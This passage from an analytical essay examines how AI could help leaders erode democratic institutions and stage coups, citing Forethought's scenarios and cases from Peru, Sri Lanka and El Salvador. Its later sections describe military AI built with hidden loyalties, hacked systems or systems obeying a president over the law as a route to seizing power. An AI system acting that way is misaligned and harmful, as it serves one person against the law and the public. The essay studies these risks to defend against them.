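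The danger is greater for work that takes many employees but few approvals, such as monitoring critics or choosing whom to audit. With AI, one willing official could approve what thousands of employees once had to carry out. Those employees could also have leaked the plan to journalists, giving the opposition time to respond. Requiring human approval at the top does not restore the protection that came from needing so many people.

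#### Opponents and courts have AI too

Opposition parties, journalists and campaign groups can use many of the same tools. AI can help them read a long bill, compare it with existing law and prepare a legal challenge overnight. This would be useful in a legislature like El Salvador's, which approved and ratified major constitutional amendments in a few hours. Forethought recommends sharing strong AI capabilities widely so that no leader has exclusive access to them.

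Equal access would not make the two sides equally fast. In the steel case, the opponents filed within weeks and then waited almost a year for a ruling. Judges could use AI to prepare, and courts can move quickly when they choose. Sri Lanka's took four days to suspend the dissolution of parliament. But a court that must hear both sides and explain its decision cannot speed up as much as an agency that only has to publish a rule.

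Saving labor therefore helps a government most where it can act first and defend itself later, as with executive orders, investigations and interim rules. It helps much less where someone else must agree beforehand, as with a Senate confirmation or a constitutional amendment. A government could also gain an advantage by taking so many actions that they reach court faster than judges can deal with them. Zerzan described the Transportation Department's plan as "flooding the zone". But rushed documents are easier to challenge. Ascher and Lewis argue that a court could strike down a rule if officials had approved a model's reasoning without scrutinizing it.

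### Whether a final seizure has to wait

A leader can try to seize power permanently before democracy has fully eroded. Self-coups have always been a way to set aside every date on the institutional calendar at once. They are risky because a leader needs other people to cooperate. Pedro Castillo's attempt in Peru failed within a day without the army's support.

Weakening institutions first can make seizing power safer for a ruler. One who already controls the courts and the police has fewer people left to persuade, and may never need to seize power openly. Spending years weakening institutions is therefore partly a substitute for military support. A ruler who could use force without persuading soldiers would have much less reason to spend those years.

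This is the main danger that Forethought describes. In its scenario, autonomous weapons and robots have replaced many soldiers. If these systems put the president's orders above the law, the president could use them to take power. Someone else could do the same by hacking them or by building them with a hidden loyalty. Only part of the army would have to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out of the way. Davidson and his co-authors also describe how a small group could use advanced AI to design and build its own weapons in secret, even if the state's forces were not automated.

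None of these routes requires a vacant court seat or a two-thirds majority. Some erosion might still come first, because a president who has weakened Congress and the courts could more easily have military AI designed to obey the president personally. But getting the AI designed that way could take one procurement decision and a compliant defense ministry, much less than Orbán or Erdoğan needed to entrench themselves.

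As of December 2026, armies still depend on human soldiers, so a leader who wants to seize power must win over enough of them or be sure they will stand aside. If that changed, a fixed election date could make a coup more likely. A president who expected to lose in November would have a reason to act in October, before a successor could change the chain of command. Forethought therefore proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to carry out a coup, a rule unrelated to the calendar.
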